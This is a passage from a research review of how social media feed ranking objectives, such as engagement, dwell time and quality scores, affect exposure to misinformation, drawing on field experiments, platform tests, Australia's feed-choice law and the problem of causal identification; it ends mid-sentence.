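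The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account but did not check whether the posts were true. The type of account does not settle this, since activists can post accurate information and some news organisations are unreliable. The experiment shows that a feed ranked mainly by engagement can change whom people follow and what they think about current events, but it does not show whether people saw or believed more false claims.

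### Re-ranking a feed without the platform's help

The X experiment could only compare the two feeds that X offered. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking themselves. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared, sent the posts to a server and displayed them in a new order. This took about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed.

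A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and biased treatment of politicised facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. After three days with no changes, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week, each with its own control group. In the first, which had 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the second, which had 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

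People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

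The re-ranking had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, but the study was too small to rule one out. The repost rate was 0.46% in the group shown fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of that size would matter a great deal to a platform if it were real.

Nobody fact-checked the posts, and only one of the eight features, the biased treatment of facts, resembles misinformation. The experiment is more useful here for showing that outside researchers can randomise the order of a live feed without the platform's permission, which earlier researchers needed.

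*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, its extension gave 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of the two also demoted toxic ones. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with ones that both sides would probably value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources, matched to the person's interests.

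Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, and the overall index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. News knowledge didn't change, which is a little surprising because one of the rankings was designed to increase it. But pooling the results could hide an effect from a single ranking.

The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the normal feeds there. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform could achieve more than they did. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, well under half the number of participants.

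The extensions in both studies re-ranked posts by their content or by who would value them. *It's the Algorithm* reports an experiment that demoted misinformation sites specifically, although in search results. The trial, run with the search engine DuckDuckGo, covered more than 463,000 pages of results for searches about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The researchers counted Russian state-affiliated outlets as misinformation sites. On a random set of pages, they pushed these sites well down the list, and the share of pages on which someone clicked one fell from 5.84% to 2.90%. A milder demotion cut clicks by 29%. Panels with accurate information about the war made no significant difference to clicks on these sites.

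Each step down the page of search results cut the odds of a click by 26% for misinformation sites and 21% for news sites. People who search are looking for something in particular, so these numbers may not apply to feeds. But the result shows that position has a strong causal effect on how many people open misinformation, as the Reddit experiment found for posts in general.

### Does seeing less misinformation change what people believe?

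Unlike the experiments above, one from the 2020 election project was designed mainly to change exposure to misinformation on a social media feed. A team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in *Science Advances* in July 2026 as *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020: Concentrated exposure but no attitudinal effects*. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes the design in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Nearly 16,000 users agreed to take part, and Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them.

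The experiment used the same three months and the same two-strike definition of untrustworthy sources as the chronological-feed experiment. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% in the targeted feeds. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), average daily views of untrustworthy content on Facebook were 2.6 with the treatment and 5.6 without it. On Instagram they were 10.6 and 22.9, so the treatment cut views by about 54% on both platforms. The 70% and 54% figures are compatible if participants also saw these sources in parts of the apps that the experiment didn't change.

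The researchers chose ten outcomes in advance for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no statistically significant effect on any. They also found none among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, though the estimates for this group are less precise.

This is the best evidence so far on whether reducing exposure to misinformation changes beliefs, and it counts against the idea that a modest change in ranking would quickly make people better informed. How strongly it does so depends on how much the treatment changed.

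The treatment changed very little for the average Facebook participant, removing three of the roughly 250 posts they saw each day over three months. An effect from so small a change would be hard to detect even with this many people. Even if a treatment does nothing, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction between two groups of 8,000 people. Stray and colleagues' effect on polarisation was about that size. The margin for chance differences is wider for each platform separately.

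The average also hides large differences between people. For the median user, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of posts on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received about 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up at least 14% of everything they saw on Facebook. If misinformation mainly harms this small group, an average over all participants would barely show the harm.

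These heavy consumers may also be the hardest to influence. In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the study's authors, says that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may seek it out to reinforce them. AdNews reports that most exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow. A ranking system still determines how high those posts appear, and the X experiment suggests that ranking can also influence whom people follow. But someone who has been reading a conspiracy page for years is unlikely to stop believing its claims just because it disappears from their feed for three months.

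Rizoiu also objects that the study could count only what fact-checkers had caught. Meta's partners published around 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software matched their verdicts to many more posts, but a source without two strikes counted as trustworthy however misleading it was. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines without a fact-checker's label had 46 times the total impact of those with one. If anything like that holds for politics, the treatment group still saw most of the misleading content it would have seen otherwise.

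The emergency measures matter here too, because they had already removed some misinformation from everyone's feeds before the treatment removed more. Participants were volunteers. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics had the final say over the text and took no money from the company.

The experiment took place under a system that Meta has since dismantled in the United States. Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025, so no new strikes accumulate. The paper warns that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably, but its results can't show how a large rise would affect beliefs.

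### Larger doses and longer use

Another experiment from the 2020 project tested a much larger change by paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram. According to Iyer, it involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The comparison group stayed away for only one week.

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who left Facebook knew less about the news but were better at telling true claims from false ones, and were slightly less likely to believe three false claims. This is randomised evidence that Facebook in 2020 made people somewhat more likely to believe falsehoods, but it doesn't identify the cause. Leaving Facebook removes the misinformation that fact-checkers missed, but it also removes arguments in the comments, posts from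 friends and everything else on the site, and gives people more time for other sources. In a 2018 study, by contrast, people's political knowledge became less accurate after a month without Facebook.

Li and colleagues studied the same question without random assignment, by following people over time. YouGov surveyed one panel of 1,400 Americans in up to five waves around the 2020 election, and a second panel of 1,200 in up to seven monthly waves during the pandemic, from December 2020 to June 2021. It also recorded the websites and apps used by participants who agreed to tracking, 624 in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

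Before each wave, the researchers looked for stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and turned them into short statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers used these ratings to calculate a score, where 1 means telling true from false perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average score was about 0.75.

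People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not score significantly worse. People's scores also did not fall significantly in periods when they used a platform more than usual. The second comparison is more informative because it compares each person with themselves, which removes stable differences such as education. People who said they used YouTube more did slightly better in both panels, as did those who said they used Twitter more during the pandemic. The tracking data showed neither pattern, so Li and colleagues suspect that both patterns come from errors in how people reported their own use.

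A study like this can miss an effect if something else changes at the same time. For example, someone might use Twitter more during a big news event but also read more newspapers that week, which could cancel out any harm from Twitter. The scores also cover only widely shared claims on two subjects that journalists and fact-checkers were watching closely.

Time on a platform is also a different quantity from the dwell time in a ranking formula. Two people could each spend an hour a day on Facebook, one reading about gardening and the other about rigged voting machines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that total time can't distinguish them. Their result makes it unlikely that an extra hour on a platform does much harm to the average user's grasp of the facts, but a ranking that filled the same hour with more falsehoods could still do harm.

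### Engagement weights against dwell weights

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to feeds that weight either engagement or dwell time and then measured misinformation. The experiments above compare a platform's whole ranking with a chronological feed, remove certain posts, or re-rank posts by content. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the ranked feed used both kinds of signal, so switching to a chronological feed removed both at once.

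Companies run randomised tests of how they use viewing time, but the results they publish are about usage. LinkedIn reported time spent and visits from the test of its long-dwell model. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) describes a trial on a commercial video platform with tens of millions of daily users, in which an existing model and a new model of watch time each served 5% of traffic. Average watch time, the main target, rose. *SWaT* (2024) reports a five-day trial on a larger video platform, where better prediction of watch time increased total viewing and the number of videos people watched. Neither trial compared watch time with likes or shares, and neither reports whether the extra videos were accurate.

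Facebook's internal test changed only the weight given to angry reactions and measured the effect on misinformation. It compared two versions of an engagement score, so it doesn't show whether ranking by dwell time would spread more or less misinformation than ranking by engagement.

Outside researchers could now run the missing comparison between engagement-ranked and dwell-ranked feeds. A browser extension can record how long each post stays on screen and which buttons people press. Researchers could use those records to predict dwell time and button presses, then sort the same batch of posts by predicted dwell time for some participants and by predicted button presses for the rest. The extension that Stray and colleagues built already re-orders the top 30 to 50 posts each time a feed loads.

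Such a test would probably understate the difference between the two objectives, because the platform would already have picked the batch using its own mixed score. It would also need many participants. If untrustworthy sources supply 2.6% of posts, as they did on Facebook in 2020, detecting a 10% relative increase in that share would take roughly 59,000 posts per group, assuming posts are independent. Because a minority of users see most of this content, researchers would have to recruit far more people than that assumption implies. Detecting a change in belief would be even harder.

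## Does changing the objective reduce misinformation, and at what cost?

Several platforms have tested adding signals other than engagement and dwell time to their ranking formulas. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results at a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using a platform and that adding ratings of quality can keep them longer, but they had much less evidence on misinformation.

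### What engagement ranking does for a platform

Companies care about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. To measure it, several platforms have kept a random group of users on a feed that is roughly chronological, sometimes for years. These users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. Cunningham and colleagues cite four public results:

| Test | Effect of a roughly chronological feed |
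|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018, after 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020, over three months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020, over three months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, group set up in 2016 | about 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These figures measure the effect of each platform's whole ranking system, so they probably overstate the effect of rewarding likes and replies alone. They also cover only the people whose feeds changed. If everyone's feed became chronological, people might post differently, and none of these tests could detect that.

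To find the ranking weights that maximise retention, a company would need to run many large experiments lasting months, so in practice it tries only a few combinations. Data on past behaviour is a poor substitute for these experiments because someone who comments often may return for reasons unrelated to the feed. Workshop participants shared a rule of thumb that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or following an account, matter more for retention than a quick like. They also found it more useful to know how many seconds a person spent on a post than whether the person saw it.

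### Putting quality into the score

A quality score rates a post or its source, and is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, from software trained on their ratings, or from a simple measure such as how much search traffic a page gets. The platform multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the mixed score:

$$S=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(u,i)+w_T\,E[T]+w_Q\,q(i)$$

The quality term $q(i)$ depends on the post $i$ but not on the viewer $u$ or how they are likely to react, so it can lower the ranking of a post that scores well on every behavioural signal. A dwell term rises with predicted viewing time, whether the post is useful or alarming.

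In the earlier three-post example, the mixed scores were 0.084 for the accurate report (A), 0.0925 for the startling false headline (B) and 0.236 for the false claim that provokes argument (C). No dwell weight could rank A above C. Suppose a quality score from 0 to 1 gives A 0.8 and each false post 0.3. A then ranks above B once the quality score's weight, $w_Q$, exceeds 0.0085 ÷ 0.5, or 0.017, and above C once it exceeds 0.152 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.30.

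The second change has larger drawbacks than the first, which has few. At a weight of 0.30, quality adds 0.24 points to A's score, nearly three times as much as everything else combined. An error of 0.1 in a post's quality rating would then move its score as much as a change of six percentage points in its chance of a like. The platform would also lose activity, because 100 showings of C produce about 7.9 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, compared with 5.6 for A. If the rating system fails to detect that B is false and also gives it 0.8, B stays above A whatever the weight.

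Short tests can exaggerate how much engagement a platform loses by ranking for quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. After a month they were more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Both quality measures would have looked like mistakes in a typical launch test, which lasts a week or two.

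However, these are only two cases, and neither measured exposure to false claims or belief in them. The Facebook test mainly switched off the terms for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements, so it is better evidence about annoying content than about false content.

Many workshop participants had seen quality fall as predicted engagement rose, especially for political and health posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that outsiders can't confirm this from the posts users see. Suppose a feed shows only posts whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post that scores 9 for engagement needs only 1 for quality, while a post that scores 1 for engagement needs 9. The most engaging posts in the feed will therefore tend to have the lowest quality, even if engagement and quality are unrelated across all available posts. This makes lists of low-quality viral posts weaker evidence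 against ranking by engagement than they appear.

### Surveys and approval from both sides

A platform can ask viewers what they think of posts instead of rating the posts itself. It shows a random sample of viewers a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The sample can include people who never press "like". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but the predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its predictions explain about 4% of the variation.

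Predicting which posts users would call "worth your time" may help reduce misinformation, even if the predictions are rough. When Facebook added these predictions to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. This result and Facebook's removal of the weight for angry reactions are among the most direct evidence that changing the scoring formula can reduce exposure to misinformation. However, the 12% figure comes from a single short test on political posts, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the effect on engagement.

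The question a survey asks matters as much as the method. Participants said that people answer differently when asked whether a post is "good for the world" than when asked whether they like it. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way is partly another form of quality rating, although it may be easier to defend to users.

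Buttons for hiding or rejecting posts can serve a similar purpose. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, though that category covers hostility more than falsehood.

Platforms can also reward approval from people who usually disagree with each other, an approach called bridging-based ranking. Suppose 30% of left-leaning viewers and no right-leaning viewers like one post, while 12% of each group like another. If the groups are equal in size, the first post ranks higher on total likes, with 15% of all viewers liking it compared with 12% for the second. If each post is scored by its approval in the less enthusiastic group, the second ranks higher, with 12% compared with zero.

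Facebook found in 2020 that comments supported by people of differing politics tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. Twitter uses the same principle, called bridging, to choose which Community Notes to display, and its researchers found that the chosen notes did better at correcting false information. But people may judge a note, which responds to a claim, more carefully than a post they scroll past. Bridging also offers little protection against a false claim with no political side, such as a miracle cure that appeals to people on both sides.

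Studies of other alternatives have so far shown more benefit for tone than for accuracy. In a two-month test described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform just as much. In the Twitter audit, ranking by users' stated preferences reduced hostile posts, but Milli and colleagues caution that it may reinforce echo chambers.

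### The price of credibility on Reddit

Moehring's study of Reddit's largest politics community measures the downside of promoting credible news. The community's default feed wasn't personalised. It sorted posts by votes and age, and a post needed ten times as many net votes to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later.

Reddit published its ranking code until 2017, so Moehring (2023) could recalculate the scores and find neighbouring posts that were almost tied in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*. Such posts should be about equally appealing, so a gap in the comments they later received can be attributed to their positions. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments.

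Moehring used these estimates, along with records of which articles each person had commented on, to simulate other ways of ordering the feed. When the simulated feed maximised each person's expected comments, people who usually discussed credible publishers continued to do so, while those who usually discussed less credible publishers saw and discussed even more of their articles. An average over all users would hide much of this divergence, which matters because a small group already sees most of the misinformation.

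The next simulations rewarded comments on articles from credible publishers as well as comments in general:

| Simulated ranking | Total comments | Credible publishers' share of the average user's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, comments only | baseline | baseline |
| Personalised, balances comments and credibility | −2.0% | +6.8 percentage points |
| Personalised, maximises comments on credible news | −5.0% | less than twice that gain |
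| Same order for everyone, comments only | about −2% | no meaningful improvement |

A platform can get more than half of the available improvement in credibility by giving up 2% of comments, and the rest by giving up another 3%. Switching off personalisation reduces activity about as much as changing the objective to the balanced ranking, but does little for credibility.

The simulation can't show how publishers would respond if the ranking rewarded credibility. It also covers only comments, and someone who comments on an unreliable article may be explaining what is wrong with it. The community's rules required every post to link to a news article and copy its headline exactly, which probably kept out a lot of the misinformation found elsewhere. The 2% loss may therefore not apply to a video app or a feed full of plain-text claims.

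### Can dwell and engagement correct each other?

YouTube's 2012 switch to ranking by watch time supports using dwell time to counter clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

That evidence concerns disappointing videos rather than false ones. Participants in the Yourfeed experiment looked slightly longer at sensational posts, so adding dwell time to the ranking objective may not reduce the spread of false stories.

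Facebook tried the opposite remedy when it changed its ranking in 2018. In its own test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. After the change, unreliable news outlets gained engagement relative to reliable ones.

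Combining the signals can catch posts that do well on only one of them, but not a false post that people both spend a long time looking at and argue about. Stricter formulas such as Li and Gao's threshold on predicted replies have the same weakness.

### Chronological and non-personalised feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large platforms to let people opt out of personalised recommendations, and Moehring notes that American bills such as the Filter Bubble Transparency Act would do something similar. A platform could show everyone who opts out the same list of popular posts instead of a chronological feed, and that list would still be ranked by engagement.

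In June 2018, Reddit added a feed like this to its iPhone app as a News tab, with popular posts from selected news communities. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) found that more people then engaged with news, but that low-quality engagement, as measured by votes, grew relatively more. The result may not carry over to a feed that replaces a personalised one, because the News tab was an extra.

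Australia has gone further by focusing on the feed that opens first. In September 2026, its government proposed "My Feed, My Way" as part of a wider online safety law. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026).

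Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as McGuirk reports in *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election. For now, Australians' feeds have not changed. According to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), the law lets the communications minister set rules on which services must offer the choice and how it will work, but those rules have not been made yet. The wider duty to prevent foreseeable harm has a 12-month transition, and the maximum fine for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

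The plan leaves the choice to the user rather than requiring the "chronological defaults" that Hutchinson (2026) attributes to it in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. GeekRadar points out that the plan also doesn't settle how a platform orders posts from followed accounts. A platform could still sort those posts by predicted replies unless the minister's rules prohibit it.

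### Arguments over the default

Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, supports the Australian plan as a protection against health misinformation. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), Nickel argues that misleading health claims spread fast when they are sensational or frightening, and that people shouldn't have to become experts to use social media safely. A feed of followed accounts would protect people from false claims by strangers whose posts the platform recommends, but not from false claims by accounts they already follow. Those accounts supplied most of the untrustworthy content people saw on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

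Other supporters of regulation think an opt-out is too weak. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Wilkes's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (2026), wants the safer setting to be the default, along with limits on what ranking systems may optimise for. Pearlman reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off until users ask for them.

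Evidence on settings supports the concern. Only 0.72% of people turned on a Meta feature for hiding like counts when it was off by default, whereas 35% left it on when it was on by default. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Australia's notification should help because it is harder to overlook than a buried setting. One platform at the workshop increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

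If many people switched to a chronological feed, some might see a larger share of untrustworthy or abusive content. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed showed more untrustworthy sources. In Twitter's long-term chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than for other users, but the group saw 38% fewer posts overall. If the 8% refers to the share of posts, the group still saw about a third fewer marginally abusive posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67).

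A platform that stops personalising its feed can show followed accounts in time order and still demote posts that fact-checkers have rated false, so much of the risk depends on how it builds the alternative feed. The wider Australian duty may encourage companies to keep such demotions, which is also what its critics fear. The American ambassador, David Brat, said the threat of large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), from Australia's own Office of Impact Analysis, lists overly strict moderation as a possible side effect. This objection applies mainly to the duty to prevent harm, since letting people choose a feed doesn't require a platform to remove anything.

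### Does engagement show what people value?

Platforms argue that ranking acts on users' behalf by finding posts they would otherwise have to search for. They can point to the retention results, in which people with chronological feeds use the platforms less for months or years. That is hard to explain if ranked feeds offer them nothing they value. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies similarly say people claim in surveys to prefer a feed without algorithms but engage less when they get one. Hutchinson replies that less time on social media might be good for people.

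Retention is better evidence of value than a single click, because returning next month is a more deliberate choice than stopping at a headline, but it still doesn't distinguish value from habit. Mark Zuckerberg conceded part of the critics' case in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

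The long-running tests of quality terms are also evidence that engagement does not fully measure what people want. Removing Facebook's quality terms left people less active two years later, which should not have happened if predicted likes and replies captured everything that users valued.

Moehring suggests letting users set the weights, including one for publisher credibility. This would keep the benefits of personalisation without leaving the judgement entirely to the company. But nobody knows what weights people would choose, and those who see the most misinformation might well set credibility to zero.

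## Why is it hard to blame the objective itself?

People who propose changing a feed's weights assume that the weights affect how much misinformation users see. Testing this assumption requires estimating how exposure to misinformation would change if the platform changed the ranking objective and nothing else.

Let $M(o,d,c)$ be the share of misinformation among the posts people see when a platform uses objective $o$, demotions $d$ and candidate posts $c$. The effect of rewarding engagement instead of dwell time is

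$$M(\text{engagement},d,c)-M(\text{dwell},d,c)$$

with the same demotions and candidates on both sides. Studies that compare ranked and chronological feeds measure something closer to

$$M(\text{mixed},d_1,c_1)-M(\text{chronological},d_0,c_0)$$

where all three can differ, so any of them could explain the result.

"Nothing else" is also ambiguous, because people will react to the new objective even if the platform leaves the rest of its system alone. The objective's effect on the first day may be quite different from its effect two years later, when users follow different accounts and creators post different things. The later effect matters more for policy, but experiments lasting weeks or months mostly measure the earlier one.

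### A worked example

Suppose 4% of posts in a chronological feed are untrustworthy. Ranking by engagement alone would raise this share to 5%, but the platform also demotes posts that fail fact-checks, which lowers the share in its deployed feed to 2.5%. People view 100 posts a day in the chronological feed and 200 in a ranked one.

| Feed | Untrustworthy share | Posts viewed | Untrustworthy posts viewed |
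|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 4% | 100 | 4 |
| Engagement ranking alone | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Engagement ranking with demotions | 2.5% | 200 | 5 |

A study that compares the chronological feed with the deployed one will find that ranking lowers the untrustworthy share by 1.5 percentage points, because the objective adds 1 point and the demotions remove 2.5. If the study counts posts instead, it will find that ranking raises exposure from four untrustworthy posts a day to five. Both findings are correct, but neither isolates the effect of the objective. To measure that, researchers would need the feed in the middle row, which is ranked without demotions and never shown to users.

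Real demotions don't stay constant either. As Bagchi and colleagues pointed out, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking during the 2020 experiment.

Even the rise from 4% to 5% might come from the posts by strangers that a ranked feed usually adds, not from the objective. If 4% of posts from followed accounts and 6% of posts from strangers are untrustworthy, a feed split evenly between the two will average 5% untrustworthy posts, even if it picks at random within each group.

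Researchers also can't measure the effects of the objective and the demotions separately and add them up, because the same demotion can work under one objective and fail under another. In the earlier three-post example, suppose the platform halves the score of C, the false claim that provokes argument. If the feed ranks on actions alone, C falls from 0.200 to 0.100, still above the accurate report's 0.060. If it ranks on dwell alone, C falls from 0.036 to 0.018, below the accurate report's 0.024.

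### Signals that overlap

Comparing engagement ranking directly with dwell ranking would avoid the problems of a chronological baseline, but the two signals are correlated. Participants in the Yourfeed experiment, for example, looked longer at posts they liked or shared.

If engagement and dwell-time scores put mostly the same posts at the top, switching from one to the other will barely change the feed. A small difference in misinformation would then reflect that overlap, and both objectives could still be worse than some third option. Past records don't separate the two signals well either, because people often spent a long time reading the false posts they argued about.

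Setting the dwell weight to zero doesn't remove dwell time from the system, since a model can still use past viewing times to predict who will reply. Researchers would also have to choose a measure of dwell time, because expected viewing time and the chance of a long view can rank posts in opposite orders.

### Misinformation that researchers can't count

A new objective can change how much misinformation researchers can detect. Suppose 5% of all posts are false, but researchers can check only those that link to a rated site. An engagement-ranked feed of 1,000 posts has 100 posts with such links, so researchers find 5 false posts. A dwell-ranked feed of the same size favours video and has only 40, so they find 2. The measured number falls by 60%, although both feeds contain 50 false posts.

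Counting false posts as a share of links would avoid the error here, but only because in this example posts with and without links are equally unreliable. If false claims are more common in video, that measure would miss the difference too.

Fact-checkers' labels cause another problem when a platform also uses them to demote posts. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers' measure of untrustworthy sources and Facebook's demotions both relied on fact-checkers' verdicts. The ranked feed was therefore likely to limit the misinformation that researchers could count, but it may have been worse at limiting false posts that no fact-checker had seen.

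### When everyone's feed changes

People pass posts on, so the ranking of one person's feed affects what others see. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes local interventions, which change things for scattered individuals, from global ones, which change them for nearly everyone. Felton writes mainly about teenage mental health, where a teenager who quits social media still has friends who use it. The distinction also applies to misinformation, because a person whose feed demotes a rumour still has friends whose feeds promote it.

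An experiment on scattered users can greatly underestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose each share of a false post leads to 0.8 further shares on average, so the expected cascade size is 5. If a new ranking cuts each person's chance of seeing the post by 10%, the experiment will show roughly a 10% fall in exposure. But if everyone's feed changes, each share leads to only 0.72 further shares, and the expected cascade size falls by 29%, to 3.6.

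*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that positive feedback can amplify an individual effect across society, while negative feedback can dampen or even reverse it. For example, if fewer people see a rumour, fewer may bother to post corrections, and those who do see it may be more likely to believe it. An experiment on individuals can't show which kind of feedback dominates.

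The effect of switching an objective off is also a poor estimate of the effect of first switching it on. Felton notes that quitting social media after years of use isn't simply the reverse of joining it, and the X experiment found a similar asymmetry for ranking.

The prediction models also change, because platforms retrain them on the behaviour that earlier rankings produced. If the treatment and control groups share a model, the treated users' behaviour can alter the control group's feeds. The two groups will then look more alike than they would with separate models.

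A small change to a feed-ranking system can have surprisingly large effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. The campaign changed the ranking of at most one of them, yet total usage rose by about 2% in the campaign week and night-time usage by nearly 15%. Positive effects on engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper suggests that a one-off change of content doesn't fully explain these effects, and examines how the campaign altered the mix of videos and their match to users. It measured usage, not misinformation, but the result is a reason not to assume that changing one ranking weight leaves everything else the same.

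### Does ranking change what people post?

An experiment on viewers can't detect a ranking's effect on the supply of posts, because both groups draw on the same supply. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have neglected this effect. People who post learn from a ranked feed which messages spread, and over time they change what is available to everyone. A ranking could therefore do serious harm even if three months of exposure to it did not change any individual viewer's beliefs.

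The argument is plausible, but it comes from a commentary, and the evidence for it is patchy. The best-known examples are complaints from European political parties and BuzzFeed about Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Those complaints were self-interested and mostly concerned hostility rather than misinformation.

The most direct test of Clementson's argument found evidence against it. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed over 3.4 million tweets by 1,207 candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 election cycle and 1,275 in 2022. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and impeachment got far more engagement than tweets about the issues voters cared about most, including the economy and health care. Clementson's argument implies that candidates should have moved towards the divisive issues, but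 they mostly kept to the ones voters cared about. Even the candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive topics were no more likely to discuss them.

Ramaswamy and Bailey partly explain this by diminishing returns, since engagement with a divisive issue falls as a candidate keeps returning to it. They also suggest that candidates have to answer to voters. An anonymous account that sells supplements doesn't, and it may earn money from every extra view, so the result may not carry over to the people who post the most misinformation. The study also concerns the topics candidates raise rather than the accuracy of what they say, and a candidate can tell the truth about guns or lie about the economy.

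Misleading accounts can become a larger share of the supply even if no account changes what it posts. Suppose 10 of 100 accounts post misinformation. Each month, 5% of the accurate accounts quit for lack of an audience, but only 2% of the misleading ones do. After a year, about 49 accurate accounts and 8 misleading ones remain, so the misleading share has risen from 10% to 14%. A study of whether the same candidates change their topics would miss this effect.

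Economic theory supports the idea that ranking affects which creators stay on a platform. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform where creators' exposure depends on the quality of their content, which gives them a reason to make an effort. When creators know things about themselves that the platform doesn't, fewer find it worthwhile to participate, and whole categories of content can disappear. The model deals with quality and effort rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that accurate creators would be the ones to leave.

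Clementson is right that short experiments on viewers can't rule out an effect on the supply of misinformation. But researchers have not shown that ranking by engagement increases that supply, let alone that it does so more than ranking by dwell time. YouTube's creators adapted when the company rewarded viewing time instead of clicks, so ranking by dwell time also affects what creators make, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

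### Separating exposure from engagement

If a platform can't be persuaded to run the right experiment, researchers can try to simulate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, from October 2026, does this for the Italian political debate on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. The model has two kinds of account: "leaders", such as politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweet them. It predicts each user's retweets of each leader as a product:

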